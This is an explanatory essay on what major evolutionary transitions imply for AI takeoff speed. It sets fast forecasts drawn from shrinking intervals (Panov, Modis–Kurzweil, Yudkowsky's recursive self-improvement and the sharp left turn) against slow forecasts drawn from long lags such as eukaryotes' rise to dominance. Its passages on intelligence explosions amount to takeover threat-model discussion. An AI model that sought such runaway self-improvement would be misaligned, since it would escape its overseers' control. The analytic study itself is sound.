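# What major evolutionary transitions imply about the speed of AI takeoff

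## Major transitions, AI takeoff and the three durations to keep apart

A major evolutionary transition is a change in how living things store and pass on hereditary information, or in what counts as an individual, after which evolution works differently. Examples include the origins of cells with a nucleus, many-celled bodies and human language, which is the last entry on the best-known list. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the idea in 1995. Since then, several writers have proposed digital technology, or artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, as the next transition, and some people have based forecasts on the comparison. Those forecasts conflict. Transitions seem to have come at shorter and shorter intervals, which suggests that an abrupt change is near. But they also seem to have taken a very long time to spread once they began, which suggests that this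 one will be slow.

Both are forecasts about "AI takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "speed" to describe different durations.

### What counts as a major transition

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry attributed the growing complexity of some lineages over the past 3.5 billion years to a series of changes in how organisms store and transmit information. Maynard Smith gave sex as an example in an interview for the archive Web of Stories, since offspring that used to get their information from one parent now get it from two. In many of the transitions, things that could replicate on their own beforehand can afterwards replicate only as parts of something larger, a feature that *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives alongside the information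 criterion. The complex cell probably began this way, when a bacterium started living inside another microbe and the two lost the ability to live apart.

*Early evolution without a tree of life* presents the eight entries on the 1995 list as changes from one state to another. The right-hand column below shows how Szathmáry (2015) treated each one in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*.

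| Before | After | In the 2015 list |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Replicating molecules in compartments | Kept, as the origin of protocells |
| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Now part of the origin of protocells |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | Kept, as the genetic code and the first true cells |
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Kept |
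| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | Now part of the origin of eukaryotes |
| Protists (mostly single-celled eukaryotes) | Animals, plants and fungi | Kept |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies, such as those of ants | Kept |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | Kept |

Szathmáry also added the origin of plastids, the compartments in which plant and algal cells carry out photosynthesis. He listed them separately because they arrived much later than the other parts of the complex cell. The revised list has seven entries. He removed sex because mating pairs do not become building blocks of anything bigger and do not give birth to new mating pairs.

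*A reassessment* reports critics' objection that the original eight transitions lack theoretical unity, and that language fits badly because people who talk to each other do not fuse into a larger organism. Szathmáry replies that the theory always had two dimensions, one about inheritance and one about individuals, and that nobody claimed every transition would show every feature. This is why the definition at the top has an "or" in it. Other biologists have drawn up quite different lists. Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution include sight and warm blood, and Eugene Koonin's six transitions include the origin of viruses. Adding or dropping an entry changes the gaps between transitions, so any measurement of those gaps depends on the list used.

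Szathmáry made two other changes in 2015 that matter for timing. He split each transition into phases, in which the new higher-level unit forms, then maintains itself, then evolves further. He also added a category of "limited transitions", which have the usual features but never led to a wide variety of new forms. *Paulinella*, for example, is an amoeba-like organism whose ancestor swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago and kept it. Much the same process led to plants, but *Paulinella*'s lineage has so far diversified far less.

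Szathmáry thinks a biologist could tell that a transition is under way in a population if units that used to reproduce separately join up, gain something from working together and show some novelty in how they inherit. Whether the transition will turn out to be major or limited is something "only phylogenetic time can tell". He would like a "transitometer" that could show whether a lineage is 20 percent or 90 percent of the way through, but he does not have one, and he considers evolutionary theory weak at prediction, especially quantitative prediction. Because the theory doesn't specify how fast transitions happen, any estimate of their speed has to come from the dates of past transitions.

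The idea that computers might belong on the list is almost as old as the list. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1999), in *The origins of life*, raised the possibility that electronic storage and transmission of information is another major transition, now in progress. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, argue that digital information will bring about a transition comparable to the earlier ones. The biologists Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey start from individuals instead: as Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes their proposal, humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. Rainey has since worked out what that would require, without predicting that it will happen, according to Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*

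### How people measure takeoff

The obvious measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from a system of roughly human-level intelligence to one far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, reports that Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

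Both of Bostrom's endpoints are hard to pin down. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, instead measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that getting from the first to the second takes 10,000 times more "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Because his metric is based on what AI could automate, it tracks capability growth, which is how fast the best AI systems improve, and would be the same even if hardly anyone used them. It doesn't measure spread, which is how fast people adopt AI and hand over a large share of the world's work to it.

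Other measures look at progress outside the laboratory. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra imagines that AI takes over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On a fast view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On what she calls a slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics of extreme AI risk expect no takeoff at all.

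A takeoff is continuous if powerful AI arrives roughly when and how an extrapolation of past AI progress would have predicted, and discontinuous if progress jumps far above that trend. Katja Grace, who studies such jumps in the history of technology, measures them in years, so a fifty-year discontinuity is an advance that would have taken fifty years at the previous rate. This is a measure of surprise. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, points out that a very fast takeoff can be continuous if it follows a steep curve that people could have seen coming, while a slow one can contain sudden jumps. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Barnett notes that technology progressed much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the recent trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

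The most frequently quoted measure is economic. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. The test is informative only because the four-year doubling must finish first. Any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which output at least doubles, provided it does not shrink over the other three years. Suppose world output grows by 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent in successive years, which roughly doubles it (1.10 × 1.15 × 1.22 × 1.30 ≈ 2.01). If growth reaches 100 percent a year only after that, the takeoff was slow.

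The word "slow" is misleading here, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, which is closer to the world economy's current rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Someone who expects AI to take a century to transform the world does not expect a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. They may well fall outside both his categories, since world output may never double in a single year, which Barnett calls "no takeoff".

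A takeoff can also count as fast by the economic test when the technology itself improves quite smoothly, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues. Suppose AI accounts for 0.02 percent of world output and its contribution grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output then grows by about 3 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third and 142 percent in the fourth, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The jump appears only in the total, because for most of that time AI is too small a part of the economy to affect it noticeably.

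### Intervals, lags and takeoff speed

Evolutionary transitions involve two different durations. The timeline below shows an invented history with three transitions, A, B and C. O marks the onset of each transition, when the new kind of entity or information system first appears. D marks its dominance, when the new kind reshapes ecosystems or societies.

```
Year   0         500       1000      1500      2000
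A      O-------------------D
B                  O-------------------D
C                        O-------------------D
```

The interval is the time between the onsets of two successive transitions, which is 600 years from A to B and 300 years from B to C. The lag is the time from a transition's onset to its own dominance, which is 1,000 years in every case here.

The next transition is labelled E here because D stands for dominance. If the intervals between transitions keep halving, E will begin 150 years after C, in the year 1050. If the lag between a transition's beginning and its dominance stays at a thousand years, E will become dominant in 2050. These predictions can both be right.

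The real forecasts work the same way. The fast one rests on intervals, such as those in Gillings and colleagues' chronology, and the slow one rests on lags, such as the time eukaryotes took to become widespread after they first appeared. The two forecasts are less opposed than they look, because intervals can shrink even if lags are long.

In real transitions, both onset and dominance are harder to date than in the diagram. An onset may be hard to place because a transition happens in stages. For language, Szathmáry puts the first words among groups of *Homo erectus* who scavenged together, then a simple protolanguage, and only later full syntax. Depending on which of these counts as the start, the onset could move by a million years or more. Dominance is even harder to date because it depends on the measure. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that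 simpler forms of life go on living beside the more complex ones after a transition, and Szathmáry grants that one can still regard the Earth as a planet of prokaryotes. If dominance meant outnumbering everything else, eukaryotes would still not have reached it. So a lag means little until someone specifies how they are measuring dominance, whether by biomass, number of species or share of economic output.

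Takeoff speed is a third quantity, and it can't be read directly from the intervals or the lags. If AI is transition E, its takeoff is the part of the lag that begins when AI reaches roughly human level, which might be long after the onset. E could have little effect for the first 990 years of a thousand-year lag, then transform the world in a quick takeoff over the last ten. A short interval means that E starts soon, but the rest could still take a decade or a millennium.

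Each forecast therefore depends on assumptions beyond its evidence. Forecasters who rely on intervals must assume that whatever brought transitions closer together also speeds up the change within each transition. Those who rely on lags must assume that AI will at least roughly follow the timetable of earlier transitions, and that the change will not be concentrated at the end.

A long lag before dominance is a delay in spread, so it bears more naturally on how quickly AI comes to do the world's work than on how quickly the best systems improve. An AI laboratory might go from human-level systems to far better ones within a year, while hospitals and courts take twenty years to make much use of them. Bostrom's definition would class this takeoff as moderate or faster, but by Christiano's it could be slow or not a takeoff at all.

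The fast forecast is that the next major transition is close and AI will bring it about abruptly, because major transitions have begun at ever shorter intervals. The slow forecast is that, even if AI's transition has already begun, AI will take a long time to transform the world, because past transitions took a very long time to go from onset to dominance.

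## The case that shrinking intervals point to an abrupt change soon

Forecasts that an abrupt change is near usually start from a list of dates, and Gillings and colleagues give one of the shortest. After DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, eukaryotes took about a billion years to appear. Many-celled organisms with a nervous system took roughly two billion more, and nervous systems capable of language took another 500 million. The later gaps are much shorter. Writing came 100,000 years after language, and the printing press came 4,500 years after writing. Almost all stored information then became digital in less than 30 years. The digital share was less than 1 percent in the mid-1980s and more than 99 percent by 2016.

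The trend in these dates is rough. The second interval is twice as long as the first, and the last figure, 30 years, is the time digital storage took to take over, not the interval since the previous transition. The interval from the printing press to the mid-1980s is more than 500 years, so the last step is about an eightfold reduction rather than the 150-fold one that the 30-year figure suggests. This weakens the fast forecast only partly, since the 30-year lag is direct evidence that one recent change in how people store information took over quickly.

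Gillings and colleagues conclude that "we are already in the midst of a major evolutionary transition". They don't forecast takeoff, and the one long-term change they project is fairly slow: if digital storage keeps growing by 30 to 38 percent a year, it will match the information in all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years. People who go further and infer a takeoff speed from their chronology usually begin by fitting a curve to the dates.

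### Panov's series and the date on which it converges

The physicist Alexander Panov fitted one of the best-known curves. His paper *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005) lists 19 "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the postindustrial economy. The category is much looser than major transitions, since it includes the end of the dinosaurs and the fall of Rome. Panov calls the list a hypothesis and thinks each date could move by up to 30 percent without harming the analysis. The gaps below use the midpoint wherever he gives a range.

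| Event | Date | Gap to the next event |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion years |
| Oxygen crisis, spread of eukaryotes | 1.5 billion years ago | 930 million years |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 570 million years ago | 335 million years |
| Reptiles lead on land | 235 million years ago | 169 million years |
| Mammals replace the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | 42 million years |
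| Apes diversify | 24 million years ago | 19.5 million years |
| Human line separates from other apes | 4–5 million years ago | 2.75 million years |
| First stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | 1.05 million years |
| Fire | 700,000 years ago | 300,000 years |
| Standardised, symmetrical stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 years |
| Neanderthal culture, burial of the dead | 100,000–150,000 years ago | 85,000 years |
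| Advanced hunting tools, widespread art | 40,000 years ago | 29,500 years |
| Agriculture | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 5,000 years |
| Cities, states and writing | 4000–3000 BC | 2,750 years |
| Empires, and thinkers such as the Buddha | 750 BC | 1,250 years |
| Start of the Middle Ages | AD 500 | 1,000 years |
| Printing and early manufacture | 1500 | 330 years |
| Steam and electricity | 1830 | 120 years |
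| Postindustrial economy | 1950 | |

Every gap is shorter than the one before it. The shrinkage is uneven: the gap before the first stone tools is about a seventh of the previous one, while the gap after fire and the gap that follows it are nearly equal. Panov's claim is that all this scatter surrounds a constant factor. He writes the date of event number n, counting the origin of life as event 0, as

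t_n = t* − T/aⁿ

Here T is the length of the whole series, about four billion years, and t* is the singularity date, when the interval between events reaches zero. The time remaining until t* shrinks by a factor of a at each event. The best fit gives a = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15. If the formula holds, plotting the time remaining on a logarithmic scale against the event number should produce a straight line, and Panov's points lie fairly close to one across nearly eight powers of ten.

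The series converges because each event leaves a fixed fraction of the time that remained before 2004. His last event, in 1950, left 54 years. Dividing 54 by 2.67 leaves about 20 years, so the next event falls in 1984. Dividing again leaves 7.6 years, which gives 1996, and once more leaves 2.8, which gives 2001. The event after that comes about a year before the end. The gaps are roughly 34, 13, 5 and 2 years, and their total never passes 54 however many are added, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never passes one. Infinitely many events would therefore fit between 1950 and 2004.

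Panov concludes that humanity lives near the end of a cycle of acceleration that has lasted four billion years. He doesn't take the formula literally. Read that way, it puts infinitely many revolutions before 2004, or before 2019 at the outer edge of his error range. He warns that the formula describes a regularity without explaining it, and that nobody should use it for serious predictions about the far future.

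The formula has failed one test outside the period it was built on, although Panov interprets the result differently. He ran it backwards to estimate how long chemistry took to produce life, and got five to seven billion years. The Earth is only about 4.6 billion years old, and he cites evidence that chemical evolution here took less than 200 million years. He suggests that the chemistry happened on older planets elsewhere in the Galaxy and that life reached Earth from space. A simpler explanation is that the formula stops working outside the range of its data, and any forecast about AI also lies outside that range, after the data ends.

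### The Modis–Kurzweil list and its hyperbola

At about the same time, Theodore Modis compiled his own list of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he predicted that a break in history, which he called the Singularity, would come in 2045.

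Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, went back to this list and did the curve-fitting that Kurzweil had not done. He turned each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 milestones a year, and found that the rates follow

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The fit has an R² of 0.999, which means that the curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate.

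The gap to the next milestone is always about half the time left until 2029. Modis dates the origin of life to four billion years ago and the first eukaryotes to two billion years ago, so half the time had passed. He dates the Industrial Revolution to 1775, when 254 years remained, and his next milestone, a group of developments that includes radio, cars and modern physics, comes 125 years later, after almost exactly half that time. Panov's formula works the same way, except that each gap is about 63 percent of the remaining time.

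Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that it can't be, because an exponential curve has no singularity date. Exponential growth takes the same time for each doubling. If milestones came once a century in 1829 and the rate doubled every hundred years, there would be two per century in 1929, four in 2029 and eight in 2129. The rate would eventually become enormous, but it would never become infinite.

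On Korotayev's curve, which is a hyperbola, the rate doubles whenever the time left before 2029 halves. It is about one per century in 1829, two in 1929, four in 1979, eight in 2004 and sixteen by the middle of 2016. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before 2029. Exponential growth follows dy/dt = ky and hyperbolic growth follows dy/dt = y²/C, where y is the rate and k and C are constants. Doubling y therefore doubles its speed of increase in an exponential and quadruples it in a hyperbola. The growth of digital storage, however steep, implies no such date, because a steady 30 to 38 percent a year is exponential.

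Korotayev had serious doubts about lists like these, including how their compilers selected and dated the events. He began to take them seriously when he fitted the same type of curve to Panov's list and got a singularity date of 2027. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and used no common sources, and their events barely match between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. The best curve-fitting evidence for the fast forecast is that two such different lists give almost the same equation.

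The R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it sounds because the data span more than eight powers of ten, so a milestone can miss the curve by a factor of two and hardly affect the fit. The singularity date is also less certain than the agreement between 2027 and 2029 suggests. Panov's own method gave 2004 for almost the same events from which Korotayev got 2027. That 23-year difference is tiny compared with four billion years, but it determines whether the predicted date has already passed.

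Some people treat the convergence as a forecast. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) extends the acceleration forward and expects a crucial branching point for civilisation near the middle of this century. Elsewhere, in a passage Korotayev quotes, Nazaretyan writes that around then "the hyperbole turns into a vertical". Korotayev thinks this is a mistake and reads the curve as a sign that the acceleration is about to end.

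### Why each change might speed up the next

A curve that fits the past gives no reason to think it will continue, so Panov turns to Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist and historian, for one. In Snooks's account, biological and technological change both proceed in stages, and the outputs of one stage become the inputs of the next. In the oxygen crisis on Panov's list, for example, cyanobacteria released oxygen as waste, which poisoned much of the life around them, and organisms that could use it took over. In 1996 Snooks put the factor of acceleration at 3, close to Panov's 2.67.

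This explains the order of events better than their timing. A stage can depend on the one before it and still take longer to reach, as animals with nervous systems did in Gillings and colleagues' chronology. Intervals shrink only if what each stage leaves behind makes the next one quicker to reach, and they shrink by a constant factor only if it shortens the wait by about the same proportion each time. Snooks's account doesn't give a value for that proportion. Panov accepts this and says that the theory supports his result but isn't quantitative.

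Alexey Fomin, whose work Korotayev reports, has a mechanism that does produce a number, at least for the human part of the series. He calculates that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution and the next. Until the early 1970s, population also followed a hyperbola, N = C/(t* − t), so whenever it grew by a factor of 2.7, the time left before t* shrank by the same factor. If a revolution comes each time population has grown that much, Panov's formula follows. The usual explanation for this kind of population growth is that more people produce more inventions, which in turn support more people.

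AI could drive a similar loop without more people. In some of the models covered in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI labour equals computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. Once AI can do AI research as well as people can, each gain in efficiency increases the AI labour available to find the next one. Growth can then be hyperbolic even with a fixed stock of chips, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

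Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, explains acceleration differently. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), he treats evolution as a search for better designs. Its speed depends on how good the nearby options are, how many resources go into trying them, and how efficiently those resources are used to search. Most innovations only improve the nearby options. Animals with specialised cells, for instance, opened up a huge range of new forms, but mutation and selection carried on as before. Sex changed the search itself by changing how genes combine. DNA arguably did so too, because it copies information more accurately and so lets organisms accumulate more of it. Yudkowsky admits that the line between the two kinds of innovation is partly a matter of taste, and that cells could fall on either side.

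Yudkowsky thinks changes to how evolution searches are rare in the history of life, and he has a good explanation. Evolution can't plan, so a change that would speed it up over a thousand generations dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two. Most of the acceleration in the record must therefore come from one discovery opening the way to others. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he gives the example of farming, which led to regular trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing. He notes that such a chain can produce exponential acceleration without any change to how the search works.

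His argument about AI therefore does not simply extend the trend. In his view, the products of past progress hardly ever improved the process that finds improvements, whereas an AI that does AI research would improve that process all the time. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he starts with progress that depends only on time, y = F(t), and then makes its speed depend on the level already reached, so that dy/dt = F(y). If F was steady progress, the result is exponential growth. If F was already exponential, the equation becomes dy/dt = eʸ, and y reaches infinity at a finite date.

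The equation doesn't guarantee an explosion, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. If F levels off, so does the improvement. A compiler, which translates code into a form computers can run, can make itself faster, but it doesn't keep getting faster. Yudkowsky expects most AI systems to stall in this way. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this leaves open which sorts of AI would avoid stalling. That is the weak point of the argument, because the mathematics describes what happens if the feedback is strong enough, and we can't tell from the history of life whether it will be.

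Yudkowsky's account of the origin of life, *The First World Takeover*, is also hard to reconcile with the curves. For nine billion years, stars formed and burned out without passing on whatever had made some of them last longer. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors, and successful changes could accumulate for the first time. He argues that nobody could have foreseen this by extrapolating earlier trends. Panov's formula also breaks down at the origin of life when Panov runs it backwards. If the trend before the largest change of all gave no sign of it, trends are a poor guide to when the next such change will come.

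### From "the next transition is near" to "it will be abrupt"

The fast forecast therefore combines two arguments, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. The curves are a reason to think the next transition is close, but they don't show how it will unfold. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to expect abrupt change once AI can improve AI, whenever that happens.

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of abruptness is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction's growth depended on how many further atoms split, on average, because of each atom that split. If that number is even slightly below one, the reaction dies away. The team added layers and withdrew control rods a little at a time, and nothing dramatic happened until the number passed one. At 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes.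 If each improvement to an AI system leads on average to slightly more than one further improvement, progress could change just as sharply, even after a gradual build-up. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact, because each improvement to a program has to be a new one, whereas atoms split in the same way every time.

A later version of the argument relies on human evolution. Quintin Pope summarizes it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which disputes it. On this view, evolution slowly built human minds, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could supply them. Training might likewise produce something inside an AI system that learns much faster than the training process does, causing a sudden jump in capability. This version requires only one past case in which a slow search produced a much faster one, rather than a series of intervals.

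One can expect acceleration without expecting a jump. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, counts life, language and AI as three great changes in what carries complex information. Cultural evolution was much faster than genetic evolution, and Qi thinks that people and AI together may speed things up again. Yet the path he sketches for science is gradual. AI systems first learn to use researchers' tools, then take over routine work, and only later become collaborators, while researchers work out step by step how to use them.

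The argument from shrinking intervals requires that change within transitions speeds up too, and Snooks's account offers some support for this. If each stage begins from what the last one produced, a short interval means that the last stage produced its first important results quickly. But something new can produce those results before it becomes dominant. Printing began in Europe some 4,500 years after the invention of writing, when most people there still could not read, so by the measure of literacy, writing led to its successor long before it became dominant.

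The argument also depends on the feedback continuing to get faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. These systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The intervals shrink as in Panov's series, but by a factor of 2 instead of 2.67.

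This works only because each trip around the loop is shorter than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that, when improvement comes in separate steps, a singularity can occur by a finite date only if the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite time. If steps have any minimum length, even one second, this is impossible, however much each step achieves. In practice, factories need time to make better chips and training a new model takes time, so a literal singularity is very unlikely.

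Takeoff can be abrupt even if the intervals between steps never shrink to zero. Suppose each step takes a year and adds the square of the current level of capability. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 after four years. A year later it is above three million. These units are arbitrary, and nobody knows whether AI research gives returns anything like that. But whether takeoff is abrupt depends much more on those returns, and on how long each step takes, than on whether the curve fitted to past transitions ends in 2004, 2029 or never.

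## The case that transitions spread slowly

Eukaryotes existed for roughly a billion years before they became the main producers of food in the ocean. Multicellular life took about as long to get from its first known fossils to the animals of the Cambrian period. The argument for a slow AI takeoff is a generalisation from delays like these.

The billion-year figures are defensible, but each depends on the chosen starting point and measure of dominance. Other reasonable choices make some of the lags a tenth as long.

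### How long eukaryotes took to matter

The oldest uncontested fossils of eukaryotes come from the McDermott Formation in Australia. Javaux (2025), in *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, dates them to between 1.78 and 1.73 billion years ago, more than 100 million years before the previous record. These cells were already sophisticated. Their shapes would have needed an internal skeleton and internal membranes, and some reproduced by budding. Older candidates include the spiral-shaped *Grypania* from Michigan, at 1.87 billion years, and some odd structures from Gabon, at about 2.1 billion. *Acritarch-like Microorganisms from the 1.9 Ga Gunflint Chert, Canada* describes *Grypania* and the other candidates as only possible eukaryotes.

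Genes can also be used to date the group. A molecular clock counts the genetic differences between living species and uses fossils of known age to convert the count to years. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, put the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes at 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes starting from the mid-Proterozoic*, used DNA from nearly 76,000 kinds of eukaryote and got about 1.78 billion. Both dates fit the fossils well, but they are less secure than their agreement suggests. If Sandin and colleagues include one disputed fossil, a possible red alga called *Rafatazmia*, their date moves back to 2.05 billion years. *A molecular timescale for eukaryote evolution* gives an older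 range of 2.39 to 1.96 billion.

The last common ancestor was not the first eukaryote, since earlier branches could have died out. Kay and colleagues dated duplicated genes to study what came before it. After a gene is duplicated, the two copies gradually diverge, so the differences between them show roughly when the duplication happened. From 135 families of such genes, they conclude that the ancestors of eukaryotes developed an internal skeleton, internal membranes and a nucleus between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago. By about 2.2 billion years ago, these cells had probably taken in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. On these dates, the complex cell took more than a billion years to assemble, and one could reasonably place its onset at 2.2 billion years ago instead of 1.75 billion.

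Geologists use molecules preserved in rock to estimate when algae became dominant. Eukaryotes, which include algae, build sterols such as cholesterol into their membranes, and these can survive in rock as steranes. Bacteria leave hopanes. The ratio of hopanes to steranes therefore gives a rough idea of whether bacteria or algae produced most of the food. According to *Food sources for the Ediacara biota communities*, the ratio was above 29.5 in 70 percent of measurements from 1,000 to 720 million years ago. Over the past 541 million years, it has most often been about 1.3.

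Brocks, Jarrett and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of algae in Cryogenian oceans and the emergence of animals*, found that bacteria were the only notable producers in the ocean until 720 million years ago. Algae then rose rapidly between 659 and 645 million years ago, in a warm gap between two glaciations that may have frozen most of the planet. The evidence for that date was thin, because the first unambiguous signs of algae, from around 650 million years ago, came from a single sample. Brocks, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *A first glimpse beneath the ice*, later found no detectable green algae in Australian rocks from the second glaciation. They now think green algae became dominant between about 635 and 620 million years ago. This moves the date by some 25 million years, which hardly changes the billion-year lag.

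A larger revision concerns the eukaryotes that lived before algae became dominant. Reliable steranes don't appear until about 820 million years ago, and *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History* treats their earlier absence as a sign that eukaryotes were scarce until then. But *Lost world of complex life and the late rise of the eukaryotic crown* (2023) suggests that geologists had been looking for the wrong molecules. Early eukaryotes probably made simpler sterols, whose remains are abundant in rocks from at least 1.64 billion to about 800 million years ago. Some of these remains may come from bacteria, so their abundance doesn't show how common eukaryotes were. If a large share came from eukaryotes, though, complex cells became widespread soon after their first known fossils.

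| Measure of dominance | Date reached | Lag from oldest fossils (1.75 billion years ago) | Lag from mitochondria (2.2 billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread and abundant, judging by simple sterols | At least 1.64 billion years ago | At most 110 million years | At most 560 million years |
| Modern eukaryotes (red algae) proliferate | About 800 million years ago | 950 million years | 1.4 billion years |
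| Algae are the main producers of food in the ocean | 635–620 million years ago | 1.1 billion years | 1.6 billion years |

Someone defending the slow forecast has a good reason to prefer the last row, because takeoff is about transforming the world, and something can be common without transforming anything. When algae replaced bacteria as the main producers, they changed how energy and nutrients moved through the whole ocean.

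However, the billion-year lag in the last row covers more than one transition. Algae are only one branch of the eukaryotes, and they needed plastids, which have their own entry on Szathmáry's revised list, so the lag includes the time before plastids evolved. In a conference abstract, Brocks and colleagues cite molecular clocks that put the origin of the algal branch at 1.7 to 1.4 billion years ago, which would make the algae's own lag roughly 770 million to 1.1 billion years. Sandin and colleagues date the same branch to 1.34 billion years ago, which would reduce the lag to about 700 million years.

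Even that figure depends on measuring dominance by food production. In Sandin and colleagues' reconstruction, the branch that includes the algae was already the most diverse group of living eukaryotes by about 1.3 billion years ago. Its lag was about 40 million years if dominance is measured by number of lineages instead.

### Multicellular life and animals

Multicellularity is harder to date because it evolved many times. Bacteria and eukaryotes have repeatedly formed simple filaments and clusters of cells. Complex multicellularity, in which cells specialise and signal to each other, has evolved only six or seven times, always in eukaryotes. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* makes this distinction and describes some of the oldest simple forms. Javaux also reports simple multicellularity in the slightly older Australian fossils.

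Large size may also have come early. *Decimetre-scale multicellular eukaryotes* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes flat fossils from China that are 1.56 billion years old, up to 30 centimetres long and nearly 8 wide. It interprets them as multicellular eukaryotes that lived on the seabed. Fossils of eukaryotes visible to the naked eye are otherwise rare before the Ediacaran period (635 to 541 million years ago), and their interpretation is disputed. If the paper is right, multicellular eukaryotes reached 30 centimetres within about 70 million years of their first fossils, and the fossil record then shows little further change for nearly a billion years.

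Multicellular eukaryotes became prominent only around the end of the Ediacaran and the start of the Cambrian, according to *Three-dimensional preservation of cellular and subcellular structures suggests 1.6 billion-year-old crown-group red algae*. Animals were pivotal because they hunted, grazed and filtered food from the water, which extended the food web in ways that microbes could not. If dominance means this kind of prominence, multicellular eukaryotes took about 1.1 billion years to reach it, counting from the 1.63-billion-year-old fossils.

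The lag is much shorter if measured from the first animals, but nobody knows by how much. A disputed sponge fossil is 890 million years old. In 2017, Brocks and colleagues attributed molecules from 659 to 645 million years ago to sponges, though *Biological diversification linked to environmental stabilization following the Sturtian Snowball glaciation* calls them only putative sponge traces. The more conservative date in *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* is 550 million years ago. The lag from these dates to the start of the Cambrian, 541 million years ago, is about 350 million, 110 million or 10 million years.

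New fossils tend to make lags longer. The oldest known fossil of a group is almost certainly younger than the group itself, so an older find moves the estimated onset back, even though it isn't evidence of how fast the group spread afterwards. Dates for dominance can move in either direction. The Australian fossils moved the eukaryotes' onset back, which added more than 100 million years to their lag.

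### Novelty and innovation

The palaeobiologist Douglas Erwin thinks that many of the lags are real, rather than gaps in the record of forms that were important all along. In *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* (2017), he separates novelty from innovation, much as the economist Joseph Schumpeter separated inventing something from making a success of it. A novelty is a feature that the organism's ancestors did not have. It becomes an innovation when it has enough impact that removing the organisms concerned would noticeably change how their ecosystem is organised or works. Erwin counts major transitions such as the eukaryotic cell as extreme novelties, which leaves open when they became innovations.

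Palaeontologists use the term "macroevolutionary lag" for the delay between a group's origin and either its diversification or its rise to ecological dominance. *Approaches to Macroevolution* warns that diversification and dominance are "two very different issues". Erwin adds that his colleagues usually count species rather than measure how abundant they are, so they have probably missed many lags.

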